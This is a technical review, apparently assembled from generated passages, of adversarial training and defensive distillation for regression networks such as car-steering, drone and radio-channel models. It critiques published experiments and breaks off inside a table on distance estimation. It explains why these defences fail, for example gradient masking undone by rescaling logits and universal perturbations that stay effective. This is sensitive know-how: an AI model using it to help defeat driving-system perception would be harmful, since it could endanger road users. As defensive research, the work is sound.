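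In the linear example, offline adversarial training stops the old attack but not a new one. The saved adversarial example is (0.6, 0.2), with the original target of 0.52. Retraining on the clean and saved inputs gives weights of (0.65, 0.65), which predict 0.52 for both, so the training loss is zero. But a new attack can lower both values of the clean input to reach (0.6, 0), where the prediction is 0.39.

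| Training | Weights | Loss on saved example | Loss under a new attack | Shift from a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.080 |
| More training on the clean input only | (0.78, −0.26) | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | 0.104 |
| Offline adversarial training | (0.65, 0.65) | 0 | 0.0169 | 0.130 |
| Full min-max solution | (0.743, 0) | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.074 |

Offline training gives the best score on the saved example but the largest shift under a new attack, where it does worse than further training without any adversarial examples. This is because it removes the model's sensitivity to one perturbation, (−0.1, +0.1), without limiting its sensitivity to others.

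A single data point exaggerates the problem, because a real dataset constrains the weights much more. But each image in the steering data of Deng and colleagues has more values than there are training images, so even a linear model could probably fit the clean images exactly in infinitely many ways. An attacker who has the retrained network can compute new gradients and look for a direction that the saved examples did not cover.

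### What three groups did instead

Three groups that applied adversarial training to regression networks used procedures that differ from the min-max method.

| Procedure | Source of the adversarial examples | When they are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Full min-max training | Strongest perturbation found within the budget | At every training step |
| Deng and colleagues (steering) | One of five attacks per retrained network | No replacement described |
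| Tian and colleagues (drones) | OTA, the optimisation attack | Never |
| Kuzlu and colleagues (radio beams) | Several attacks and budgets in turn | At most once per round |

Deng and colleagues made five augmented datasets for each of their three steering networks, with examples from a different attack in each dataset. They retrained the network separately on each dataset, so none of the 15 resulting networks trained on more than one attack. Apart from the gradient-sign attack, the per-image attacks they describe all aim at f(x) + 0.3, so unless the code also used −0.3, those examples push the steering in only one direction. That could matter for a nonlinear network, though not for a linear model, where a perturbation and its opposite have equal and opposite effects.

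Tian and colleagues generated their examples only once, using OTA. This attack is designed to stop once the outputs have moved by τ, whereas the inner maximum is the largest error possible within the whole budget. The drone's network was therefore trained on inputs that shift its outputs by about τ, rather than on worst-case inputs. They probably did not regenerate the examples during training because OTA is slow. At 7.4 seconds per image, it needs about 21 hours for 10,000 images, and repeating this for 50 passes through the data would take about six weeks.

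Kuzlu and colleagues' procedure comes closest to online training. For each budget and each attack, their algorithm perturbs the training data, adds the result to the clean data and refits the model. With their four attacks and the five budgets they list for the defence tests, this would make 20 rounds. The pseudocode does not specify whether each round attacks the latest model or the original one. Attacking the latest model would refresh the examples 20 times, compared with thousands of times in online training, while attacking the original would make the whole procedure offline.

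Each round also trains only on the clean data and the newest examples, dropping those from earlier rounds. Kuzlu and colleagues argue that a robust model must train on all types of attack with different parameters, which makes training slow. But under the min-max objective, all four of their attacks are attempts to find the same maximum, and any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at ε = 0.10. Repeating one strong attack at the largest ε as the weights change would therefore address the objective more directly than using several weaker ones, and would probably take less computation.

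Neither Deng nor Kuzlu compared fixed adversarial examples with ones regenerated during training, so their results don't measure how much robustness is lost by keeping the examples fixed. A poor result for "adversarial training" in these papers is therefore evidence about a weaker procedure than the one Madry and colleagues made standard.

### Is the original target still correct?

Adversarial training keeps the original target, which assumes that the perturbation has not changed the true value. This assumption can fail even for classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so no network should be expected to assign them that label.

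Unlike a class label, which stays the same over a range of inputs, a continuous quantity may change with every small change in the input. The original target may therefore no longer be exactly right after even a tiny perturbation.

Whether the original target is still correct after an attack depends on what the attacker changes. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, give the example of two houses that differ only in location. One is 1 km from a railway station and worth £500,000, and the other is 4 km away and worth considerably less. The owner of the second house lies about the distance to get a higher valuation. The lie changes the model's input but not the house's location, so the original target is still correct. The same is true when malicious software alters a car's camera images, because the road itself has not changed.

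Keeping the old target can still give identical inputs different targets. Suppose the second house is worth £350,000 and its owner claims a distance of 1 km. The model then receives identical descriptions of two houses with different values. If honest and dishonest owners are equally common, the prediction with the smallest squared error is £425,000, which undervalues the honest owner's house by £75,000. More data or a larger network would not help, because the input no longer distinguishes the two houses.

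Benfield and colleagues reduce this conflict by limiting how far the adversary may move the data, since a surveyor would notice if an owner falsely claimed to live next to the station. In their model, the learner first chooses a prediction function, and the adversary then changes the data to bring the prediction close to a value it desires, such as a higher price. If several changes serve the adversary equally well, the learner prepares for the one most harmful to itself. This model describes a dishonest seller better than the min-max objective does, because a seller has no reason to make the valuation too low.

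For radio channel estimation, the conflict grows with the perturbation budget. A small disturbance to the received signal does not change the channel, but the disturbed signal may look identical to one received through a slightly different channel. At the largest budgets used by Catak and colleagues, where the perturbation may exceed the signal, the input may retain little information about the original channel. Training the network to recover the original target then teaches it to predict an average. Something similar could happen in steering when a perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel resembles lane markings.

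### How much error is unavoidable?

Recent statistical theory puts a number on this conflict. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, measure the prediction at the perturbed input against the true value at the original input, which is the same assumption that adversarial training makes. They then ask how small the error can be for the best possible method on the hardest function of a given smoothness. For squared error, this minimax risk is, up to constant factors,

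r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

Here r is the size of the attack, n the number of training examples, d the number of input values and β the smoothness of the true function. A function with a bounded slope has β = 1, and smoother functions have higher values.

The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. The first term does not depend on n. Even the true function has this error, because moving the input by r along a slope of 1 changes its output by r. A method could avoid the error by fitting a flatter function, but that function would be wrong on clean inputs.

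The sum implies a critical attack size, below which the attack adds little to the error. This size shrinks as the training set grows, because a smaller attack is enough to outweigh the smaller ordinary error. With β = 1 and one input value, 1,000 examples give an ordinary squared error of about 0.01 if we ignore the constants, so an attack begins to dominate at r = 0.1. A million examples reduce the ordinary error to 0.0001 and the critical size to 0.01.

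Peng and Yang also reach the minimax rate with a method that fits simple curves to small neighbourhoods of the data. The usual neighbourhood size is already optimal against small attacks. Stronger attacks require a different size, which can be chosen from the data with little loss of accuracy. So in this setting, a defence against sufficiently small attacks cannot improve the rate at which the error falls, though it might still improve the constants.

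These rates are not very informative for camera images. With d = 49,152 and β = 1, the second term for 33,805 frames is 0.9996, so the data would hardly reduce the error. Steering networks do much better because road images are highly structured, whereas the theory assumes inputs spread fairly evenly over the whole space. The first term is more relevant, since the limit it describes comes from the slope of the true function and not from a shortage of data.

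### The harm from fitting the data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, including its random errors. This can be harmless under ordinary testing, because the network may follow the true curve almost everywhere and jump to the noisy training values only in tiny regions around the training inputs, where new inputs rarely fall.

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that every method that fits the training data exactly has additional error under attack. If a training value is too high by 0.3, an exact fit is also too high by 0.3 at that input, and the attacker can move any nearby input onto it. The extra term in their lower bound is the average, over all inputs, of the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach.

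This leads to the "curse of sample size". More training data puts more points within reach of an attack, so the largest error among them tends to be larger. For normally distributed noise, the largest of 10 errors is typically about 1.8 standard deviations and the largest of 1,000 about 3.4. More data can therefore make an exactly fitted model less robust even as it improves ordinary accuracy.

A looser fit avoids the problem. If the model is allowed to miss each training value by up to a tolerance, only noise beyond that tolerance counts, and a large enough tolerance keeps the extra term from affecting the rate. This is a practical reason to check the training error of an adversarially trained regression network. Ribeiro and colleagues' linear results concern a different setting, but they show that adversarial training with a small budget does not by itself prevent an exact fit.

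Exact fits also differ in robustness. In the 2023 experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, the exact fit with the smallest weights became more robust as the number of input values grew, but only when the attack used the norm assumed in training. When training minimised the L2 norm and the attack instead limited the change to each input value separately, the bound on the damage grew with the square root of the number of values. For steering images that square root is about 222, so a network that resists small L2 perturbations may have little protection against an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

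## How can defensive distillation work without class probabilities?

Unlike adversarial training, which depends on the attack that supplies its examples, defensive distillation needs no adversarial examples. It trains two networks in turn on clean data. Researchers first used distillation to compress a large network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student, which learns to imitate it. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept both networks the same size and used distillation to make a classifier harder to attack.

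### The original method

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. If there are two classes and their logits are 5 apart, the leading class gets 99.3% at T = 1 but only 56% at T = 20.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

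1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels with a high T, such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same T and save its probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same T.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the student to use.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", which shows that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to stop the student from fitting individual images too tightly, so that small changes to an image would change the student's output less.

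They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For 100 images from each dataset, they tried to make the classifier choose each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 input values. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Student, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Student, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
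| Student, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Student, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. The student trained at T = 1 was about as easy to attack as the original network, so almost all of the apparent protection came from the temperature rather than from training on a teacher's outputs.

### Why the attacks failed

Papernot and colleagues showed that a higher T shrinks the gradients of the probabilities if the logits stay fixed. They believed that the student's weights would preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they said the point needed further analysis.

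During training, the softmax divides the student's logits by T, so the student learns larger logits to compensate. If matching a soft label at T = 20 requires two logits to differ by 5 after the division, the raw logits must differ by 100.

At T = 20, the less likely class then has a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. At T = 1, its probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic can barely represent. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p)/T times the gradient of the logit gap, so the gradient almost disappears too. At T = 100, the same scaled gap corresponds to a raw gap of 500, and the computer rounds the probability at T = 1 to exactly zero. The gradient is then also zero and gives an attack no direction to follow.

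The measurements are consistent with this account. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

Changing the temperature after training does not move the boundaries between classes, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which one is largest. The student therefore assigns any image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 20, and the same perturbations fool it. This is a case of gradient masking, where the harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

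### How Carlini and Wagner undid it

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, restored the gradients by dividing the student's logits by T before the softmax. They found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a student trained at T = 100. Dividing 482 by 100 gives 4.8, so the rescaled student looks much like an undistilled network.

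They also simplified how the attack chooses pixels. On MNIST, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time against a student trained at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. These results give little reason to think that distillation makes a network stronger, though they don't prove that it makes one weaker, because the attack had been tuned for distilled networks.

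Carlini and Wagner's separate optimisation attack, which works on the logits and so avoids the softmax, succeeded on every distilled network they tried. It did need somewhat larger perturbations, with the average L2 norm rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Temperature does not seem to explain the increase, because its correlation with perturbation size on MNIST was only −0.05. The increase could be a small real benefit of training on soft labels, or just a difference between two training runs.

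Transfer attacks also worked. Adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, and the success rate reached 100% for the most confident examples. However, rescaling the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accept that both gradient masking and transfer defeat the original method. Their revision uses T = 1 throughout instead of a high temperature. They run the teacher 20 times on each training image, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and measure how much the logits vary. The student has an extra "outlier" class, and the more uncertain the teacher is about an image, the more probability the new label gives to that class.

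The revised student reached 97.28% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.41% without the defence. It correctly classified or flagged a large share of the adversarial examples from two older attacks when the perturbation's L2 norm was below 4. Some settings of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack still succeeded, and Papernot and McDaniel describe their evaluation as preliminary. A regression network has no classes, so an outlier class can't be added, but the spread of a teacher's predictions over repeated runs is just as easy to compute for a steering angle. The steering, drone and channel-estimation groups all started from the 2015 method instead.

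Recent surveys are critical of that method. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as no longer a reliable defence on its own. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls it weak against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but suggests it may help against universal perturbations. Deng and colleagues saw no such benefit on their steering networks.

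### A linear output has nothing to saturate

The 2015 paper limits defensive distillation to networks that output probabilities for which a temperature can be defined. Papernot and colleagues wrote that extending it beyond classification was "not trivial", because doing so would require a substitute for the probability vectors.

A typical regression network ends in a linear layer, f(x) = w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the vector of values in the last hidden layer. The gradient of f(x) is the sum of the gradients of those values, weighted by w. The linear layer does not flatten out as a softmax does, however large the output becomes.

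Suppose someone adds a temperature T to a regression network by dividing its output by T = 20 during training. To match a steering target of 0.3, the network learns a raw output of 6. Setting T back to 1 after training then produces a steering value of 6, far outside the valid range of -1 to 1. Continuing to divide by 20 corrects the prediction but restores the ordinary network and its gradients. Gradient-sign attacks would work the same either way, because multiplying a gradient by a positive constant does not change its sign.

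DroNet is a partial exception because its collision output is a probability and so could have a temperature, although the distillation loss that Marcello gives for Tian and colleagues' drone experiments does not include one. A steering network that limits its output to a fixed range with a function such as tanh is another, because it could saturate. A plain linear output lacks the mechanism behind the 2015 results, so any protection must have another cause.

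Soft labels also lose most of their content in regression. A classification teacher outputs a probability for every class, while a steering teacher outputs one number. If the driver steered at 0.30 and the teacher predicts 0.32, the student learns from 0.32, with no information about how plausible other steering values were.

### Matching the hidden layer

Deng and colleagues therefore took the extra information from inside the teacher. They had noticed that images with similar steering outputs can have quite different values in the last fully connected hidden layer. A gentle bend and a drift towards the edge of the lane, for instance, might call for the same steering for different reasons. Their student minimises

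(1/n) Σᵢ [ λ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖ + ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖ ]

Here f is the teacher and g the student, and zᵢ and z′ᵢ are their hidden-layer values for image xᵢ. The first term penalises differences between these hidden values, and λ sets how much it counts. The second penalises differences between the student's steering angle and the teacher's. The true steering angle does not appear in the formula, so the student learns only from the teacher. Deng and colleagues trained students with seven values of λ between 0.01 and 10.

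Marcello gives the same loss for Tian and colleagues' drone network, and the student again has the same architecture as the teacher. Training the two networks took 8.46 hours in total, about twice the 4.12 hours for normal training. Adversarial training took 16.52 hours.

Deng et al. and Marcello both call λ a temperature, but it works differently from T. T changes the function that the network computes, and the original defence relied on resetting it after training. λ only balances two terms in the training loss and is not used after training.

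The effect of λ also varies from network to network. Suppose the student's steering is off by 0.04 and its hidden values differ from the teacher's by a norm of 2. With λ = 0.01, the hidden layer contributes 0.02 to the loss, half as much as the steering error. With λ = 0.1 it contributes 0.2, five times as much, and with λ = 10 the steering error hardly counts. A wider hidden layer, or one with larger values, would change these ratios, so a good λ for one network is a poor guide to the right λ for another.

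### A smaller student for channel estimation

Catak and colleagues used a version closer to the original purpose of distillation, which was to train a smaller model from a larger one. Their student learns from the teacher's estimates of the radio channel. It has 6,977 parameters, compared with the teacher's 23,533, because its first two layers have half as many filters.

It is hard to tell which training loss Catak and colleagues used. They describe a softmax with a temperature, a cross-entropy loss over classes and several possible distillation losses, including one that compares hidden-layer values. But their table of settings lists the task as "Supervised Regression" and gives the last layer a Selu activation, which is linear for positive values and levels off for negative ones. A softmax would not suit this task because its outputs are positive and add up to 1, whereas the real and imaginary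 parts of a radio channel can be negative. Their pseudocode compares the student only with the teacher's outputs, but the text also mentions the true labels. They report no value for the temperature T.

Most likely, the equations come from the classification literature and the code trained the student with an ordinary regression loss. This affects the paper's explanation of the results, which attributes the defence to distillation reducing gradients to zero, as a saturated softmax does. A Selu output could flatten somewhat for strongly negative values, but nothing in the training described would push the outputs there, because the student still has to predict the channel at its normal scale.

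### What would a perfect copy inherit?

If a student reproduced its teacher exactly on every possible input, the two networks would have the same gradients and the same adversarial examples, so distillation would achieve nothing. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that ideal training would make the student converge to the teacher. They attributed the differences they observed to imperfect optimisation and a limited number of training samples.

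The same argument applies to Deng and colleagues' loss, which reaches zero when the student matches the teacher on the training images. Any gain in robustness must come from how the student behaves on other images.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher is the model from the adversarial training example, with weights (0.5, −0.3), and the only training input is again (0.7, 0.1), for which the teacher predicts 0.32. A student trained on that prediction by gradient descent from zero weights ends up at (0.448, 0.064), the weights with the smallest L2 norm that also give 0.32. If an attacker can change each input value by 0.1, the teacher's output can shift by 0.08 and the student's by only 0.051, so the student is less sensitive even though it matches the teacher exactly on the training input.

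With a second training input, (0.1, 0.7), for which the teacher predicts −0.16, only the teacher's pair of weights fits both predictions. The student therefore becomes an exact copy, and its output can again shift by 0.08.

The first student's advantage comes from starting afresh with small weights. If the true value had also been 0.32, training a new model directly on the label would have given the same result without a teacher. Such differences can easily arise in steering networks because they have too few training images to determine the weights uniquely.

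A teacher could also help by removing noise from the targets. A recorded steering angle includes the driver's small corrections, and Peng and Yang proved that fitting such noise exactly makes a regression model easier to attack. A teacher that follows the general trend and misses some of the noise gives the student smoother targets, but one that fits the training data exactly passes on all the noise because its outputs equal the labels. Deng and colleagues report their networks' errors only on test images, so it is unclear which kind of teacher they had.

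A student that imitates its teacher badly may have a low attack success rate because it responds less to the road. As with adversarial training, that rate therefore means little without the student's error on clean images.

Deng and colleagues attribute their results to distillation smoothing the gradients. This is plausible, but unlike Papernot and colleagues, they did not measure the gradients. The hidden-layer term is also an odd way to achieve smoothness. The steering output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so a student that matches that layer has less freedom to differ from its teacher than one that matches only the output. If the gains come from imperfect copying, a large λ should reduce them.

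The drone results only partly fit this prediction. Marcello reports that the defence worked best at λ = 0.1 and less well at 0.5 and 1.0, which is consistent with the copying argument. But it did very little at 0.05, even though the student had more freedom there. Some hidden-layer matching may therefore help for a reason that the argument doesn't cover. Marcello reports only one figure for each λ, so the pattern could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

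### The missing control

Training a student with λ = 0 would show how well distillation works when the student learns from the teacher's outputs alone, because this setting removes the hidden-layer term from the formula. But Deng and colleagues use "λ = 0" as a label for the original, undistilled network. Marcello's λ = 0 figure for the drone network is 99.93%, identical to the figure for the undefended network, so it also appears to come from the original network.

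Neither experiment can therefore separate the effect of matching the hidden layer from the effect of retraining. Three comparisons would do so:

| Compare | With | To isolate |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | The same network retrained on the true values from a new random start | Chance differences between training runs |
| The retrained network | A student trained on the teacher's outputs only | The effect of the teacher's targets |
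| The output-only student | A student that also matches the hidden layer | The effect of λ |

The retrained network should also use the students' loss. Deng and colleagues' formula sums unsquared distances, whereas regression networks usually minimise squared error. If the original network did so, the change of loss alone could alter robustness.

Papernot and colleagues tested the equivalent of the output-only student on a classifier. They trained a student at T = 1 from a teacher that didn't use the raised temperature of defensive distillation, and this ordinary distillation gave almost no protection. The result can't tell us whether the same holds for regression, but it is a reason to expect little protection from teacher outputs alone.

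Catak and colleagues have a partial control, because their undefended network has exactly as many parameters as the student, so the student's smaller size cannot explain why it did better. On clean data, the student's MSE was 0.0256, against 0.0277 for the undefended network and 0.0248 for the teacher, so learning from the larger network did make it more accurate. However, Catak and colleagues report no attacks on the teacher, so their results don't show whether the student inherited its robustness from the teacher or gained it from something in the distillation.

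Among the steering students, the one with λ = 0.01 comes closest to the missing control, but the hidden layer can have a real influence even at this λ. In the example above, it added half as much to the loss as the steering error did.

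## How much do the two defences help a steering network?

Deng and colleagues tested both defences on the three steering networks they had attacked. Each defence reduced the success rate of the iterated sign attack, IT-FGSM, but neither gave useful protection against universal perturbations or generator-based attacks. The results for the optimisation attack, Opt, only partly support the claim in their paper's introduction.

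### Thirty-six defended networks

The experiment used the same Udacity footage as the attacks. For adversarial training, the researchers made 15 networks, with five versions each of Epoch, DAVE-2 and VGG16, one per attack. For distillation, they trained another 21, with seven students of each network, one for each feature-matching weight λ (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10).

The paper sets α to 0.5 for adversarial training but does not define α. In the original method for classifiers, α = 0.5 gives clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss, and it presumably does the same here.

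The paper does not specify whether the researchers computed new perturbations for each retrained network or reused the old ones, but the results suggest they computed new ones. AdvGAN perturbations made for one network worked on another less than 1% of the time on average, yet AdvGAN succeeded more than 98% of the time against every retrained network. Reused perturbations could have succeeded that often only if retraining had barely changed the networks.

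### Adversarial training

The table gives attack success rates at the usual threshold of 0.3. The "same attack" rows give each attack's success rate against the network trained on examples of that attack. The "all five" rows give the lowest and highest rates across the five retrained versions.

| Network | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, no defence | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
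| Epoch, same attack | 39.3% | 90.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Epoch, all five | 39.3–53.2% | 90.3–96.8% | 100% | 99.8–100% | 99.1–99.6% |
| DAVE-2, no defence | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| DAVE-2, same attack | 12.0% | 90.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 89.5% |
| DAVE-2, all five | 11.2–16.0% | 90.3–99.6% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 89.5–96.3% |
| VGG16, no defence | 16.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
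| VGG16, same attack | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| VGG16, all five | 3.1–7.3% | 96.8–100% | 99.9–100% | 98.3–99.8% | 91.8–99.2% |

(For undefended Epoch, the paper also prints 99.9% for Opt_uni and 99.5% for AdvGAN in a second table. Those are exactly the DAVE-2 values, so they may be a copying slip, and the difference is too small to matter.)

IT-FGSM became less successful in all 15 cases. Averaged over the five retrained versions of each network, its success rate fell from 59.2% to 48.1% on Epoch, from 31.8% to 13.5% on DAVE-2 and from 16.2% to 5.4% on VGG16. Epoch was the most vulnerable network before retraining and improved the least proportionally. The best retrained Epoch network still steered wrongly on 39.3% of attacked images.

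The choice of attack used to generate the training examples made surprisingly little difference. On DAVE-2, the lowest IT-FGSM rate (11.2%) came from training on Opt_uni examples, and on VGG16 the lowest (3.1%) came from training on AdvGAN examples. Training on IT-FGSM itself worked best only on Epoch. If the networks had mainly learned to cope with IT-FGSM's particular patterns, training on those patterns should have worked best on every network. Much of the gain probably came from something all five versions shared, such as the extra training or a general tolerance of noise. Retraining a network on randomly perturbed images would have tested this, but the experiment had no such control.

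Adversarial training gave almost no protection against Opt_uni and AdvGAN. Opt_uni succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against every retrained network, including the three trained on Opt_uni examples. AdvGAN's success rate never fell below 98%, and on VGG16 it was slightly higher against each of the five retrained versions than against the original.

AdvGAN_uni is a partial exception. Training on its examples reduced its success rate from 96.4% to 89.5% on DAVE-2 and from 96.3% to 91.8% on VGG16. These reductions may be due to chance differences between training runs, and the attack remained very effective, still succeeding about nine times out of ten. On VGG16, training on any of the other four attacks raised AdvGAN_uni's success rate, to as much as 99.2%.

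### Does adversarial training help against Opt?

Deng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that adversarial training reduces the success rate of two attacks, IT-FGSM and Opt. They make this claim about both defences in their introduction and repeat it in their boxed summary of results, with the qualification "to some extent".

Adversarial training clearly lowered Opt's success rate in only three of the 15 cases, all on DAVE-2. The rate dropped from 99.3% to 90.3% after training on Opt, to 92.1% after training on Opt_uni and to 92.3% after training on AdvGAN_uni. It fell by less than one percentage point in two other cases and rose in the remaining ten. Those ten include all five cases on VGG16, where the rate was highest, at 100%, after training on Opt examples. Averaged over all three networks, Opt's success rate was 95.4% before adversarial training and 96.0% after it.

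Some of these changes could be due to chance differences between training runs, because each result comes from a single network. The five retrained Epoch networks differ by 6.5 points in how often Opt succeeds against them, and some of that spread could come from the random start of training and the order of the data. Sampling error is a smaller worry. If the researchers attacked all 5,614 test frames, it is only about 0.3 percentage points for a rate near 95%, though the true figure is larger because neighbouring video frames look alike. I would not read much into a rise from 91.2% to 95.2%, or into a fall to 90.3%. The nine-point fall on DAVE-2 is harder to dismiss, but it is the best of 15 results, so part of it may still be chance.

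The success rate could also fail to reflect a benefit of the defences. Opt has no fixed perturbation budget, so it may have needed larger perturbations to pass the threshold against the retrained networks. The paper doesn't give perturbation sizes for the defended networks.

The detailed discussion of the results is more accurate than the introduction. In the discussion, the researchers credit both defences with an effect on IT-FGSM but mention only distillation as effective against Opt.

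### Distillation

Distillation with λ = 0.1 reduced IT-FGSM's success rate on Epoch from about 60% to near 10%, much lower than the 39.3% for the best adversarially trained Epoch network. Deng and colleagues give the other distillation results only as plotted curves. They report that distillation also reduced the success of Opt but did not work against Opt_uni, AdvGAN or AdvGAN_uni.

The gain against Opt therefore comes mainly from distillation, although the introduction attributes it to both defences. On these steering networks, distillation did better than adversarial training against the only two attacks that either defence could influence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, by contrast, prefers adversarial training and describes distillation as weaker but still encouraging. The comparison is not entirely fair to adversarial training, since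 the researchers used fixed examples from one attack at a time.

The 10% figure probably makes distillation look slightly better than it is. The researchers tried seven values of λ and give no sign of having chosen among them on separate data, so the λ they quote may be the one that happened to look best on the test frames. Someone deploying the defence would have to choose λ in advance. The same caution applies to the lowest figure in each "all five" row above.

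More importantly, the paper reports no error on clean images for any of the 21 students, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement from 60% to 10% comes from robustness and how much from less responsive steering.

### What happens to ordinary accuracy?

The paper does give the error on clean images for the adversarially trained networks. The columns name the attack that supplied the training examples, and each entry is the RMSE on the test frames.

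| Network | No defence | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.0962 | 0.0889 | 0.1029 | 0.0953 | 0.1014 | 0.0888 |
| DAVE-2 | 0.1055 | 0.1119 | 0.1119 | 0.1144 | 0.1118 | 0.1162 |
| VGG16 | 0.0906 | 0.0889 | 0.0893 | 0.0875 | 0.0788 | 0.0922 |

Adversarial training made DAVE-2 less accurate in every case, by 6% to 10%. It made VGG16 more accurate in four cases out of five and Epoch in three out of five. The lowest error, 0.0788, is 13% below VGG16's original error. Robust training usually makes image classifiers less accurate, so these results are better than one might expect.

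None of these networks gained its resistance by ceasing to respond to the road. A model that always predicts straight ahead has an RMSE of 0.207, and even the least accurate retrained network is far below that. DAVE-2 did become slightly more like the straight-ahead model, as its squared error was 74% lower than that model's before retraining and 68% lower after training on AdvGAN_uni. AdvGAN_uni also succeeded least often against this retrained version, so some of its apparent robustness may come from steering less responsively.

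Overfitting may explain the split. VGG16 has 68 million parameters and Epoch 34 million, while DAVE-2 has 6 million. Adversarial training limits a network's sensitivity, as the linear examples showed. This may help a large network trained on 33,805 frames, while a small one has less sensitivity that it can lose without harm. Three networks are too few to establish this explanation.

A larger comparison suggests that the type of training example matters too. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) used several robustness methods to train steering networks on four other driving datasets. Two methods, AdvBN and AugMax, use gradients to make adversarial examples. The others alter images without gradients, mostly by changing colours and adding blur or noise. On DAVE-2, the mean absolute error on clean images, presumably in degrees, was as follows:

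| Training method | Uses gradients? | SullyChen dataset | A2D2 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 3.35 | 8.07 |
| AdvBN | Yes | 5.06 | 8.56 |
| AugMax | Yes | 3.43 | 8.79 |
| AugMix | No | 3.21 | 8.16 |
| MaxUp | No | 4.40 | 8.17 |
| Shen's method | No | 3.08 | 7.74 |
| AutoJoin | No | 2.86 | 6.79 |

Both gradient-based methods made DAVE-2 less accurate on both datasets, which agrees with what Deng and colleagues found for the same design. But Shen's method and AutoJoin made it more accurate, so a small network can benefit from training on some kinds of altered images. AutoJoin also trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one. Without that part, the network's error on SullyChen was 3.09, still lower than with ordinary training.

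The mix of perturbation strengths used in training also affects accuracy. AutoJoin picks each strength at random from a range that starts at zero. When Villarreal and colleagues raised the minimum so that the network no longer trained on nearly clean images, its error on SullyChen rose from 2.86 to between 3.10 and 3.46. A designer who trains only on strongly perturbed images should therefore expect to lose some accuracy on ordinary ones.

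AutoJoin also looks robust to adversarial examples. On A2D2, Villarreal and colleagues scored each network by the share of predictions close enough to the true angle, averaged over six tolerances. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the score of an ordinary DAVE-2 from 78.0% to 50.1%, but lowered AutoJoin's only from 84.7% to 81.1%. However, these were transfer attacks, in which the researchers made the images using a network trained on clean data and then showed them to the defended networks. Perturbations rarely transferred between steering networks in the earlier experiments, so this is an easy test to pass. Multi-step PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, but it left the ordinary network with a score of 51.1%, so the PGD attack was probably weaker than it could have been.

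### A useful control from a distance estimator

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison with random noise that the steering experiment lacked. It studies a related driving network, the one inside Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. This network's outputs include an estimate of the distance to the car in front. An attacker who makes that car seem further away could cause a collision.

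They altered only the part of each video frame that shows the car in front, using Gaussian noise and three attacks: FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack, which optimises a patch from frame to frame. They then retrained the network on 9,600 altered frames, either all of one type or an equal mixture of all four. The table gives the average error in metres when the car in front was within 20 metres.

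| Retrained on | Error under FGSM | Error under Auto-PGD | Error under CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
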